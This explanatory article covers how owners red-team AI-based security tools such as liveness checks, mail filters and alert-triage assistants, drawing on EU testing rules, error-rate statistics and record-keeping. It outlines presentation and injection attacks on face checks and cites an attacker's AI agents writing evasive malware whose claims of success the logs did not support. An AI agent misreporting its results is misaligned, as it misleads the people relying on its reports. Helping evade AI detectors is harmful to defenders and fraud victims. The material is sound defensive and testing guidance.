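# Internal adversarial testing of AI-based security and access-control systems

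## AI security tools and the teams that attack them

Internal adversarial testing is the practice of attacking one's own security system, with permission, to find out how it fails. The systems covered here use artificial intelligence to decide what or who gets through, such as a file, an email, a new bank customer or a visitor at a school door. Either the operator, which runs the tool, or the vendor, which makes it, can do the testing, and "owner" means whichever of them is testing its own tool. The red team carries out the attacks. Owners have to repeat the tests because earlier results may describe a model that the vendor has since replaced.

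### What the tools do

A malware detector checks whether a program is malicious. One example is Play Protect, the scanner that comes with Android phones. Google says it runs more than 350 billion app scans a day, and in 2025 it identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google's own store.

Mail filters do the same job for messages. Gmail's filter blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, according to Google's *Gmail* page, and Google reported in *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) that it stops more than 99.9% of phishing and malware attempts. That percentage covers all hostile mail, including crude bulk mail, so it doesn't show how often the filter stops messages built specifically to get past it, which are what a red team sends.

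Face and voice matching compares a fresh sample with a stored one, such as a selfie with the photo on a driving licence, or a caller's voice with a recording the bank holds. A liveness check tests whether the sample comes from a live person who is present. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active checks, which require the user to blink or move their head, from passive ones, which use a picture or video the phone has already taken.

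Other tools monitor behaviour. They raise an alert when, for example, someone tries one common password against many accounts or a program opens sensitive files it doesn't normally use. Online services also use behavioural monitoring to tell automated sign-ups from human ones. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi et al., 2025), the US government's rules for checking identities online, lists it among the protections against automated attack.

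The makers of the Evolv Express, a weapons scanner that stands at doors, sold it as a way to find weapons without making people empty their pockets. The US consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), counted these scanners in over 800 schools across 40 states.

Security monitoring produces more alerts than staff can read, so vendors now sell language-model assistants that read them first. Microsoft offers one that weighs the evidence behind an alert and explains its verdict in plain language. It closes alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves the rest open for an analyst. An attacker who can get the assistant to classify a real alert as a false alarm therefore gets past the analyst as well.

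### A remote identity check, from camera to decision

Suppose a customer opens a bank account from home on a phone, with no staff member on the line. The steps below follow the workflow and limits that Temoshok and colleagues set out, though the order varies by product.

1. The customer photographs a driving licence. Software looks for signs of forgery and compares the machine-readable code with the printed text, and the bank's identity service checks the details against an official or otherwise credible source. The software may accept at most 10% of fraudulent documents and reject at most 10% of genuine ones.
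2. The customer takes a selfie. Face-matching software compares it with the portrait on the licence. It may wrongly match two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons, and may fail to match a person with their own picture at most once in 100.
3. A liveness check examines the selfie, or a short video, for signs of a fake. Fewer than 7% of impostors' fakes may get through.
4. The system compares each score with a threshold, the value at which the decision changes from accept to reject. If everything passes, the service opens the account and sends a notice to an address that it has already confirmed.

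The limits of one in 10,000 and 7% aren't directly comparable because they cover different attackers. The first applies to strangers who show their own faces, and the second applies to people who present a likeness of the victim. A good photo of the victim ought to match the victim's licence, so the face matcher can't stop it.

Attackers can deceive the system in two ways. In a presentation attack, they show the camera something false, such as a printed photo, a mask, a second phone playing a video, or a doctored licence at step 1. In standards, the defence is called presentation attack detection. In an injection attack, they feed forged images into the system between the phone's sensor and the software that makes the comparison, for instance with a program that imitates a camera. Nothing false then needs to be in front of the lens.

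Liveness checks give some protection against injection, because the forged video still has to look live. Temoshok and colleagues judge that protection insufficient and also require services to look for fake cameras, emulated phones and phones whose built-in restrictions the user has removed. The same deepfake can be used in a presentation attack, by showing it to the camera on a screen, or in an injection attack, by inserting it into the data stream behind the camera. Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* distinguishes the defences by what they protect, with presentation attack detection covering the camera, deepfake detection the image, and injection attack detection the pipeline. A red team that only holds masks and photos up to the camera learns very little about the pipeline.

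### Two error rates and one threshold

Liveness checks have two standard error measures. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one type that the tool lets through. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users whom the tool treats as attackers.

In an invented example, a liveness check scores every selfie from 0 to 100, where a higher score means the selfie is more likely to show a live person. The tester runs selfies from ten honest users and ten printed photos through it.

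| Who or what was at the camera | Scores |
| --- | --- |
| Ten honest users | 48, 61, 72, 79, 84, 88, 90, 93, 95, 97 |
| Ten printed photos | 5, 9, 14, 20, 27, 33, 41, 55, 68, 82 |

The tool accepts any score at or above the threshold. Everything else follows from where the owner puts it:

| Threshold | Attack acceptance rate | Genuine-user rejection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 40% | 0% |
| 50 | 30% | 10% |
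| 65 | 20% | 20% |
| 75 | 10% | 30% |
| 85 | 0% | 50% |

The model is the same in every row. An owner who wants to report that no photo got through can choose a threshold of 85, but the system will then reject half the customers. An attack acceptance rate therefore can't be interpreted without the customer rejection rate at the same threshold.

An attack success rate also means little if it mixes attack types. Suppose the red team tries ten silicone masks in addition to ten photos, and six masks score 75 or more. At a threshold of 75, the success rate is 10% for photos and 60% for masks. The pooled rate is 35%, and the tester could lower it to about 15% by adding 90 photos that succeed at the same rate as the first ten.

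Schools have met this trade-off at the door. According to the FTC's complaint, Evolv's scanners missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and someone then used it to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate went to 50%. Evolv later introduced a setting that was meant to catch more knives, and conceded that it would still miss some, that false alarms would rise and that schools might need more staff. (Evolv settled with the FTC without admitting wrongdoing, as the BBC reported.)

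### Why ordinary software testing falls short

If a login form accepts an empty password, it does so every time until someone fixes it, but a liveness check that has rejected nine printed photos may accept the tenth without a bug in its code. One successful attack is enough to prove that the attack can work. Testers learn almost nothing from a single failed attack, and they need statistics to determine how many failures would count as proof.

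Results also depend heavily on test conditions. Howard and colleagues, working with the US Department of Homeland Security, ran selfies of 634 volunteers through nine commercial liveness checks. The vendors had set their own thresholds, aiming to reject 1% of honest users. In office lighting, seven of the nine products kept rejections below 3% on all three phones tested, but only one did in dim light. Product C rejected almost nobody in office lighting on any phone, but in dim light it rejected 66% of users on an iPhone 14 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. The study measured only the rejection of honest users, so it doesn't show how dim light affects attacks.

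This is why Howard and colleagues separate three kinds of test. A technology test runs the algorithm on a fixed set of stored images, which is cheap and easy to repeat. A scenario test, like theirs, uses people to imitate real use. An operational test takes place in the real setting, where tools that looked promising in other tests can fail. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes a trial in which a detector that reads disturbances in Wi-Fi signals kept flagging binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The maker blamed the false alarms on "environmental challenges".

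An AI security tool can change even when its operator leaves every setting alone, because the vendor can update the model. Temoshok and colleagues recommend that identity services run internal tests on the vendor's update schedule, in addition to the periodic independent tests they require. Operators also change tools, sometimes without thinking of it as a change. For example, analysts can correct Microsoft's alert-reading assistant on email alerts, and once they approve a correction as a lesson, the assistant applies it to similar alerts later.

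The last difference is that attackers adapt. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. Several US states used the company's face recognition to check benefit claimants, and people wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures of somebody else. In research, people often publish a defence that holds against known attacks, and others then break it with an attack designed for it. One group got past 13 published defences this way. NIST advises testing any defence against strong adaptive attackers, meaning attackers who know about the defence and change method in response.

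The design of any test includes how much the attacker knows. In white-box testing, the red team has access to the model's internal parameters. NIST treats this as the worst case and gives that as the main reason for doing it. In black-box testing, the red team can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which is closer to most real attackers' position. This is less of a handicap than it sounds because recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and use the results against the real one. In grey-box testing, the red team has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters.

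White-box access helps a red team find more weaknesses, but it can also draw the team towards elegant mathematical attacks that real attackers may not bother with. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that someone had altered to evade it, by methods such as cropping and blurring. A red team that skips such crude methods would have missed these evasions.

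### Who attacks, who defends and who knows

The team names come from security exercises that are older than these tools. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) governs realistic attack exercises at large banks and other financial firms. It defines the red team as the internal or external testers, the blue team as the staff who defend the organisation's systems without knowing that a test is under way, and the control team as the small group of insiders who know about the test and manage it.

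The test is kept secret because staff who expect an attack watch more closely than usual, so the result would not show how they normally perform. But a guard who doesn't know about the test and finds a dummy weapon in a bag may well call the police, and somebody has to be able to stop that. The regulation therefore requires the control team to learn of any detection and contain the response if it escalates. In purple teaming, there is no secrecy, and attackers and defenders work through the attacks together.

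The European Commission also distinguishes this kind of exercise from a conventional penetration test, which often examines a single system in isolation. Both are useful for testing AI tools. Testers can show 500 masks to a liveness check in a laboratory without a blue team, because nobody is defending the system, but they need one to find out whether the fraud department notices when a mask gets through.

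An internal tester is a red-team member who works for the organisation under test or its corporate group. An outside tester may be a hired firm, an accredited laboratory or a university group. A vendor has the model's parameters and can run white-box tests, but it doesn't have the operator's lobby, lighting, customers or staff. The operator has all of those but usually has only black-box access to the model. Some companies are both vendor and operator, such as Google, which makes and runs Gmail's filter.

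### The kinds of evidence

Evidence on how well owners test these tools comes from statistical theory, laboratory tests and internal teams' attacks on tools in use. Statistical theory shows how many attacks a tester must try before a low count of successes is meaningful. Laboratory tests of face and liveness checks follow published standards, so they allow products to be compared under equal conditions, but they don't predict how a product will perform in a particular lobby. Internal teams' attacks on tools in use can show whether a weakness in a model is still exploitable despite the other defences around it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how researchers got a malicious PDF through Gmail, under certain conditions, by causing the service to send it to the wrong scanner.

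Audits of US airport screening cover enough years of covert tests to show whether anyone fixed the problems testers found. Surveys and interviews record what organisations say they do. Vendors' reports are the most plentiful evidence and the hardest to assess, because vendors sell the products they report on. Outside checks show how accurate vendors' figures are, and rules on independence exist because those figures are sometimes inaccurate.

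## How a recurring exercise is run

The most detailed public procedure for attacking one's own systems comes from EU financial law. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), available on EUR-Lex, requires large financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which a red team uses the methods of the firm's likely attackers on its live systems. The European Commission's 2025 regulation, which defines the red, blue and control teams, sets out the steps and deadlines. Few firms have to take part. A payment company, for example, normally must do so only if it handled more than €150 billion of payments in each of the previous two years.

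The Commission wrote these rules for whole organisations, including their staff, procedures and computers, not for AI tools. A bank could follow every step without testing its face recognition system with a fake face. The rules are a good model for deciding who knows about a test, who can stop it and what happens afterwards. They include no step for measuring a tool's error rates, so the owner of an AI tool has to add one.

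### The procedure for financial firms

A public authority starts the process by notifying the firm, and the authority's test managers follow the exercise to the end. Most of the times below come from the regulation, but the suggested time for the test plan comes from the European Central Bank's manual for such tests, the *TIBER-EU framework* (2025), on which the Commission based its procedure.

| Step | Time |
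| --- | --- |
| Scope document, with the approval of the firm's management body | Within 6 months of the authority's notice |
| Threat intelligence from an outside provider | Typically about 4 weeks |
| Red team's test plan | 2 to 3 weeks, as a guide |
| Covert attack on live systems | At least 12 weeks |
| Red team's report | Within 4 weeks of the end of the attack |
| Blue team's report, replay and purple teaming | Within 10 weeks of the end of the attack |
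| Summary and remediation plan | Within 8 weeks of the authority's notice that both reports are complete |

A firm that uses all the time allowed and attacks for the minimum 12 weeks needs about 14 months, plus the time the authority spends reviewing documents.

The firm lists all its critical functions in the scope document and gives a reason for each one it leaves out of the test. For each function it includes, it names the computer systems involved, notes which ones an outside supplier runs, and sketches the "flags", the goals the red team will try to reach. A flag might be the ability to change a payment record.

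The threat intelligence provider must come from outside the firm, even when the testers are employees. It works out who is likely to attack the firm and what they could find out beforehand, such as leaked staff passwords, web addresses that resemble the firm's own, and employees' posts about their work. It then proposes attack scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three. The provider's report must include an attack on availability (customers can't use the service), one on integrity (someone alters data) and one on confidentiality (someone reads data they shouldn't). At most one of the chosen scenarios may be based on a speculative future threat.

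The red team turns the scenarios into a test plan. The plan lists which techniques the team may and may not use, how far it may go in deceiving staff, and the route it expects to take to each flag. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks because the team has to get in, move through the systems to the flags, and get out again. The team reports to the control team and the test managers at least once a week, and the ECB also recommends daily meetings.

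Testers who get stuck can receive a "leg-up", meaning information or access that lets them move on to the next stage. The ECB allows this because testers have to work to a deadline and within the law, unlike real attackers, who may have months to prepare. The control team might, for instance, give them an ordinary employee's account on the internal network, but it shouldn't hand over a flag or switch off a security control. Testers have to log every leg-up, because their later results show only what an attacker could do after getting that far.

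When the attack ends, the head of the control team tells the blue team about it, and the red and blue teams each write a report. The two teams then hold a replay, going through the attack step by step on a shared timeline to compare what the red team did with what the blue team saw. A purple teaming session then covers what the attack left out, such as a route the red team had no time to try or what would have happened if the blue team had responded differently. The ECB advises firms to delay the final clean-up until after both sessions if they can.

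### Keeping the test secret

So that the blue team behaves normally, the firm tells only people who need to know about the test, and they use a code name for it. The control team includes someone at the top of the reporting chain for serious incidents, so it can intervene before the firm alerts outsiders.

The blue team may still notice something. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) suggests either using a cover story, such as a small local penetration test, or pausing until staff are less alert. It warns that red teams commonly make the mistake of resuming with the method the blue team has just caught.

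If the test's secrecy cannot be restored, the test can continue in the open as a last resort, with the test manager's agreement. One way to do this is catch-and-release, in which the blue team reports each detection to the red team through a dedicated channel. Once the red team confirms that the activity is part of the test, the blue team lets it continue, for example by unblocking an account.

Keeping a test secret from the blue team can be dangerous. If a real attack begins during the test, the blue team has to distinguish the real attackers from the testers. It may also shut down a critical service to contain testers who would never have harmed it. Staff who suspect a test may stop following their normal procedures. If the blue team has already called the police, the control team should halt the test immediately.

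### Limiting the risk to live systems

DORA requires tests on live systems, which means that a mistake can crash a service or destroy or expose data. The Commission and the ECB limit that risk with rules for each stage:

- Before the attack, the firm checks that it has backups and can restore from them. The control team assesses what could go wrong, including damage that the blue team might do in response.
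- The red team gives the control team its web domains, email addresses and the digital fingerprints of its files. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), this lets the control team tell the test from a real attack. The control team can also point out periods to avoid, such as the weeks when the firm is preparing its quarterly accounts.
- Testers may not destroy equipment without authorisation, make uncontrolled changes to data, deliberately interrupt critical functions, attack systems outside the scope or disclose the results. The ECB adds blackmail, threats and bribery of employees to the list.
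- The control team can stop the test at any time. If the red team finds a critical weakness, the control team can start fixing it without waiting for the 12 weeks to end.
- Afterwards, testers remove their malware, shut down the channels they used to control it, and securely delete any passwords they captured.

### Adapting the steps to a face login

In a hypothetical example, a bank's customers log in to its app with their face. A vendor supplies the liveness check and the face matcher. After three failed attempts, the app offers a video call with staff. Customers who change phones can call the helpdesk to register their face again.

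The scope should cover every route into an account. If it covers only the liveness check, the red team will never test whether an attacker can bypass that check by persuading the helpdesk to register a new face. The scope should also include the fraud team that is supposed to notice a strange login afterwards.

If the liveness check runs on the vendor's servers, the bank can't authorise all of this alone. DORA makes financial firms responsible for getting their vendors to take part. If a test might harm the vendor's customers outside DORA's scope, the vendor can agree to hire an external tester for a pooled test, which covers several financial firms and is directed by one of them. A vendor that serves fifty banks would probably prefer this to fifty separate tests. A pooled test of the vendor's service would still leave each bank to test its own helpdesk, and its own threshold if it has one.

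Before any attack, the testers measure how the system treats genuine users. In *Verifying the Verifier*, NetSPI, a security firm that sells such tests, describes its method. Its testers submit authentic samples through each route and record what a legitimate submission looks like from start to finish. Then they submit fakes and look for departures from that record.

A few samples are enough to show how the system behaves, but the bank needs many volunteers to measure how often it rejects honest users. The volunteers should use the same phones as the red team, in the same lighting. In Howard and colleagues' study, one product rejected most faces of any kind in dim light. A red team testing masks in that light might have seen most of them fail and wrongly credited the product with spotting masks. The bank should also count how many genuine customers end up on the video call and how many of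 them staff turn away.

The bank then fixes the model version and the threshold. Keeping the version fixed can be difficult because the vendor may release an update during the 12 weeks. The bank could ask the vendor to hold the update back, but customers would then go without any improvement it contains. It's usually better to let the update through, repeat the measurements on genuine users and report the results for each version separately, because a pooled error rate wouldn't describe either version.

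Testers also need to fix the number of attempts the app allows. If a mask has a 5% chance of getting through each time and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, chance of succeeding within three attempts and about a 40% chance within ten. In practice, a mask that has failed once may well fail again, so testers should measure the success rate per login session as well as per attempt. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024), an industry group's criteria for biometric products, has separate entries for rate limits, the rejection of genuine users, presentation attacks and, for remote face checks, injection attacks.

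The outside intelligence provider can help choose the attack types by finding out which fakes criminals are using against similar banks. Published standards help with the rest, though the bank may need more than one. For instance, the European specification described in iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection* gives guidance on planning tests of injection attacks but does not cover tests of presentation attacks.

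The requirement for three kinds of scenario, covering confidentiality, integrity and availability, also works well here. An attacker who uses a deepfake to read a victim's account statements breaches confidentiality. One who gets the helpdesk to replace the victim's registered face with their own breaches integrity, and can then log in without a fake. An attack on availability would try to lock genuine customers out, for example by using up their login attempts. Testers who think only about masks and photos could easily miss attacks on availability.

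The red team also needs faces to imitate, and it shouldn't use customers' faces without their consent. NetSPI prefers test data with the same structure as real data but no real identities. That works for many document checks, but a face login compares a registered person with someone in front of a camera, so a realistic test needs some real people. Volunteers should consent in writing to having masks and deepfakes made of their faces, and the consent form should state who will hold the material and when they will destroy it. The volunteers can then register test accounts that look like ordinary ones.

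Asking for consent makes the test harder to keep secret, because people who have lent their faces know that it is coming. The bank can avoid recruiting from the fraud team and the helpdesk, or ask the red team's firm to find volunteers. Outsiders may also find it easier to refuse, because the request doesn't come from their employer. The staff on the video calls won't have consented to the test. The ECB requires the test plan to set ethical limits on deceiving people and to explain how the testers will protect the privacy of those involved. A bank might, for example, count the mistakes made on video calls without recording who made them.

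If every mask fails, the control team can give the red team a leg-up, such as a logged-in session on a test account, to find out whether the fraud department notices what happens next. Lowering the threshold instead would show the bank only how a weaker system performs.

Testers should make most of their attempts on the liveness check openly, on a separate copy with the same model version and threshold, because hundreds of fakes of each type would lock accounts and set off alarms on the live system. A few carefully prepared covert attacks on the live service can then test the parts that depend on people: whether staff on the video call accept a deepfake, whether the helpdesk follows its rules, and whether anyone investigates afterwards. These attacks are too few to estimate the model's error rate.

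When cleaning up, the bank also has to delete the test accounts and stored face data, and make sure that no fake remains in its records as an example of a genuine customer. Some tools, such as Microsoft's alert-reading assistant, learn from staff corrections, so a test could teach them something false.

### How often to repeat it

By default, DORA requires a full threat-led test at least every three years, though the authority may ask a firm to test more or less often. Firms must also run appropriate tests at least once a year on every system that supports a critical function, but these can be ordinary vulnerability scans or penetration tests. The ECB describes its own tests as snapshots. A vendor that updates its model every quarter releases twelve versions in three years, and a 12-week attack will test only one or two of them.

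Some rules already tie tests to changes. Under DORA, institutions that hold securities or stand between the two sides of a trade must assess vulnerabilities before they deploy or redeploy any application that supports a critical function. FMA's *DORA*, a guidance page from the Austrian financial regulator, lists larger changes, incidents and upgrades as triggers for testing at firms more generally. Temoshok and colleagues similarly advise that identity services should test on the vendor's update schedule.

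A trigger doesn't have to set off the whole 14-month procedure. For the invented bank, a sensible division might be:

| What has changed | What to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| The vendor has updated the model | Genuine-user measurements and all attack types, on a copy |
| The bank has moved the threshold | A recount of the stored scores, and a check on how many customers now reach the video call |
| Criminals have a new attack tool | That attack type and variants of it |
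| The helpdesk has new rules for recovering accounts | Covert attempts on the helpdesk |
| Nothing that the bank knows of | The full covert exercise, every three years or sooner |

A change to the threshold is the easiest to deal with. If the testers kept the score of every genuine user and every fake, and the model is the same, they can calculate both error rates at the new threshold without running new attacks. If they recorded only "accepted" or "rejected", they have to repeat the tests.

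New standards can also create work. The Kantara Initiative certifies services against the US identity guidelines, and Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that Kantara's criteria now cover the detection of injection attacks. A service that has tested only masks and photos would need to add injection attacks to its exercises.

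Automation can bring the interval down to hours. Amazon Science's *How Amazon uses AI agents to anticipate and counter cyber threats* describes a system in which AI agents act as both the red and blue teams. The red agents run attack techniques on isolated copies of Amazon's systems. The blue agents search the logs to see whether the company's detection rules caught the attacks, and write better rules if they didn't. A person approves each change before it goes live. Amazon says the whole cycle takes about four hours, compared with weeks by hand, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the system can test more than 200 techniques in 90 minutes.

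In one case, the agents generated 64 variants of a technique in which a hijacked computer opens a connection back to the attacker. Their improved rule caught every variant and raised no false alarms in an hour of real log data. This result is impressive but not conclusive, because an hour is a short time to look for false alarms and a human attacker's variants might differ from those generated by the system that wrote the rule. Tests on isolated copies also leave out the analysts who would have to act on an alert. A bank could similarly run stored deepfakes through each new version of its liveness check overnight, but someone would still have to hold the masks up to a phone.

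Attackers can automate their testing too. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an intruder the company discovered in May 2026. The intruder was using about a dozen AI agents, working through a commercial coding assistant, to write malware and test it against detection products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. The agents produced nearly 80 modules that tested more than 70 ways of avoiding detection. The intruder had also set up a machine without any detection product as a baseline.

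People were still in charge and reviewed the results between rounds, according to Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*. The agents reported many failures at first and then almost universal success, but Sophos found that the recorded output didn't necessarily support these reports. Amazon's system guards against that sort of error by requiring its agents to back up every claimed attack with time-stamped logs. Sophos later linked the intruder to ransomware and data theft, so at least some of the work was probably usable.

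Sophos estimates that the agents cut each development cycle from weeks to days. The case shows why a yearly test can go out of date even when the model stays the same. An attacker with a private copy of a detector can fail as often as necessary, and the defenders may see only the version of the attack that works. Sophos caught this laboratory because the test machine had registered itself under a customer's account and set off alerts. This is a single case, from a company that sells one of the products under attack, and it doesn't show how common such laboratories are.

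How often a test should be repeated depends partly on how easily attackers can automate that type of attack. Malware and injected video are software, so an attacker can produce and try many variants in a day. Owners therefore have reason to repeat those tests every few weeks, even if their own systems haven't changed. Silicone masks still take time to make by hand, so testing them with each new model version may be enough until someone finds a faster way to produce them.

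## What the records should contain

An owner who repeats a test every few weeks will sometimes get a different result. The tool, the attacks, or the people carrying them out may have changed, and the owner can find out which only if the testers recorded all three last time.

For exercises on whole organisations, the EU's rules for financial firms are again the most detailed public model. The European Commission prescribes the contents of five documents:

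| Document | Author | Required contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red team report | Testers | Systems attacked; flags reached and missed; attack paths and techniques that worked and that failed; departures from the plan; leg-ups; what the testers know of the blue team's actions; weaknesses, with severity, root causes and recommended fixes |
| Blue team report | Defenders | For each step of the attack, what they detected and the matching log entries; their evidence; their view of the testers' findings; their own root cause analysis; lessons; topics for purple teaming |
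| Summary | The firm | Scope and the reasons for it; scenarios; attack paths, flags, departures and leg-ups; detections; safety measures; weaknesses and root causes; an outline of the fixes |
| Remediation plan | The firm | For each finding: the shortcoming, root cause, proposed fix, priority, expected completion, who is responsible, and the risks |
| Attestation | The authority | Dates and length of the attack phase; functions in scope, including any that went untested; whether the firm used internal testers; documents the authority examined |

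### The details that go missing

The records should include attacks that failed. Testers can easily leave these out, because clients want to hear about weaknesses and a page of failed attacks looks like padding. But if an attack on the helpdesk succeeds this year and last year's report lists the same attack as a failure, something has probably got worse since then, such as staff training. Without that earlier record, readers can't tell whether the weakness is new or has existed for years.

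The records also need to explain why the testers missed a flag, although the Commission doesn't explicitly ask for this. A red team would list a flag as "not reached" whether it spent three weeks trying and failing to change a payment record or ran out of time before trying, but it learns something about the payment system only in the first case.

The report should list each leg-up beside the flag it helped the testers reach. If the control team gave the testers a logged-in session and they used it to move money, someone who saw only the list of captured flags might conclude that an attacker could get past the login too. The report should also record departures from the plan, since omitting them can mislead readers in a similar way. If the testers moved an attack from Tuesday morning to Sunday night, the blue team's slow response may only reflect weekend staffing.

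The blue team has to match each step in the red team's report with its own log entries, because a lack of response can have several causes. If no tool raised an alert, the firm needs better detection. If a tool raised an alert that nobody opened, the firm may need more analysts or fewer false alarms. If an analyst opened the alert and dismissed it, the analyst may have lacked training or information.

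Log entries may be deleted before the blue team looks for them. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks and the red team has another 4 weeks to report, so the blue team may not see the list of attack steps until day 112. A firm that deletes its logs after 90 days would by then have lost the entries for the first three weeks. The control team knows the dates in advance and can arrange for someone to keep a copy, preferably someone who already archives logs, so that the request doesn't reveal the test.

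The Commission requires each team to do its own analysis of the root causes of successful attacks. This is useful because the teams know different things. The testers may blame an outdated server, while the defenders know that they asked twice for the money to replace it. Auditors of US airport screening found that a list of failures is hard to act on if it doesn't include the causes.

In the remediation plan, the firm must describe the risk of leaving each weakness unfixed and, where relevant, the risk of fixing it. The second risk matters a lot for security tools, since a stricter tool usually turns away more honest users. Owners should add a field for a retest, because the Commission's list of contents doesn't include one and a firm can otherwise complete its plan before anyone has checked any of the fixes.

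The authority issues the attestation so that authorities in other EU countries can recognise the test. The attestation doesn't have to include anything about flags or weaknesses, so a bank whose red team captured every flag could hold much the same attestation as a bank whose red team captured none.

### Extra fields for an AI tool

None of these documents has to include an error rate. For each round of attacks on an AI tool, the testers should also record:

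| Field | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| Version of the model and of the software around it | Nobody can tell which version has the weakness |
| Threshold | Nobody can interpret the error rates |
| Device and capture conditions, such as phone, camera and lighting | A tool that rejects everyone in dim light looks good at spotting masks |
| Attack type | A hundred easy attacks can hide ten dangerous ones |
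| Attempts and successes for each type | "We got in with a mask" could mean one success in two attempts or in 500 |
| Score of each attempt | The testers must repeat the attacks whenever the threshold moves |
| Which defence stopped the attack | The owner may credit the wrong one |
| The human reviewer's decision, separate from the tool's | The tool gets credit for fakes that a person caught |
| The attack samples | Nobody can try the same attack after the fix |

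Most of this list works for other tools with small changes. For a malware detector, the capture conditions are the test computer's settings, including whether the detector could consult the vendor's servers. For a weapons scanner, they include what else was in the bag, and the human reviewer is the guard who decides whether to search it. For an assistant like Microsoft's, which learns from analysts' corrections, the version has to include the corrections in force on the day of the test.

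Some fields are harder to fill in than they look, but the definitions in ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing liveness checks, can help. The standard groups fakes made by the same method into one "species", even if they show different people's faces. An attack type depends on the species, the attacker's aim (to pass as someone else or to avoid recognition), the degree of supervision, and how the attacker interacts with the sensor. Using a silicone mask at a staffed desk is therefore a different attack type from using the same mask at home.

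An attack can be a single attempt or a whole transaction with several attempts, and the record has to specify which. It also has to list the liveness and face-match decisions separately. APCER covers only the liveness check. ISO/IEC define another measure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, for fakes that get through the full system, including the face match. A mask with convincing skin might pass the liveness check but look too little like the victim to match. If the testers record only the final rejection, the liveness check will seem to have caught the mask.

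Some fakes get no response, for example because the software doesn't detect them as faces. The standard has a separate rate for these. If 40 of 100 masks get no response and 6 get through, the tester could report a success rate of 6%, or 10% by counting only the masks that got a response. Readers can work out either figure if the record includes all three numbers.

The standard also includes an example that shows why testers should rate each species separately. A liveness check catches every fake from nine species and none from a tenth, so it detects 90% overall. A competing product catches 85% of the fakes from each species. ISO/IEC consider the first product less secure, because an attacker who discovers the tenth species can get in every time. They consider it more secure if something else prevents attackers from using that species. When evaluators grade attacks by the knowledge, skill,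 resources and motivation they require, the standard's headline rate for each grade is the rate for the most successful species.

ISO/IEC warn that another laboratory may not reproduce an error rate, because the rate depends heavily on the skill of the person holding the mask. The record should therefore include who carried out the attacks and how much experience they had. Otherwise, an owner who replaces a skilled tester with a beginner may think the tool has improved.

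This standard covers only attacks at the sensor. For injection attacks, the contents list of the European specification CEN/TS 18099, published by iTeh Standards, separates the injection method, which is how false data gets in, from the injection instrument, which is the false data itself, such as a deepfake. Every record should make the same distinction, because each has its own defences. A tester who writes only "injected deepfake, blocked" hasn't recorded whether the software detected the fake camera or the fake face.

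Under the specification, evaluators also rate how hard an attack is. They consider the time, expertise and equipment it takes, how much the attacker must know about the product, what access the attacker needs to the product and to the victim's biometric data, and how closely anyone is watching. They rate finding an attack and carrying it out as separate phases. An attack that takes a specialist a month to find may take someone else ten minutes to repeat. Testers should log their hours as they go, because they are unlikely to remember them accurately at the end.

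European standards bodies approved the specification for provisional use in 2024. According to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026), the updated European standard for identity proofing requires independent testing against the specification. A test laboratory now offers such tests, and Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned date for an international standard. That standard will probably score attacks by complexity, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Owners who have recorded methods, instruments and effort separately should be able to sort their old results into the new complexity levels without repeating the attacks.

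Data that the tool doesn't use yet can also be worth keeping. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics* investigates whether a phone's movements during a selfie can help reveal fakes. A phone held in the hand moves slightly, while a phone on a stand may record unusually little motion and an emulated phone may record none. An owner who saved only the pictures from past attacks couldn't test this defence against those attacks.

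### Names for attacks

One tester may write "deepfake" and another "virtual camera" for the same attack. Shared naming schemes help an owner compare its results from year to year and with other people's.

The best-known catalogue of attacks on AI is ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE. iProov (2025), a company that sells liveness checks, describes it as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, based on real-world attacks. One ATLAS case study comes from iProov's red team, which got face-swapped video past the liveness check in a mobile identity check. PromptRiskDB's *Live Deepfake Image Injection to Evade Mobile KYC Verification*, an unofficial copy of that case study, labels the last three steps Evade AI Model, Impersonation and Financial Harm.

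The red team evaded the model and impersonated the victim. This caused no financial harm, though the entry notes that it could have. An internal record should distinguish what happened from what could have happened at every step, because readers tend to remember the worst outcome on the page. PromptRiskDB also labels the case an "exercise" rather than an "incident", and owners who file tests and real attacks together need the same label.

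*Beyond ‘deepfake’* (Singal, 2026) reports that Persona, an identity-verification company, and researchers at the University at Buffalo have launched a more specialised scheme for selfie fraud, the Digital Taxonomy of Fraud, to give the industry a common language. The term "deepfake" alone is too vague for test results. Persona's own report on selfie fraud sorts failed checks into presentation and injection attacks, and leaves out selfies that failed because of poor lighting or a covered face. A red team should also count such failures separately, since a fake that failed because the room was dark may work in daylight.

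Fraud teams and security teams often keep separate records of the same attack. MITRE has a second scheme, the Fight Fraud Framework, meant to bring their knowledge together, starting with fraud against banks. It could help describe what an attacker does after getting through the face login.

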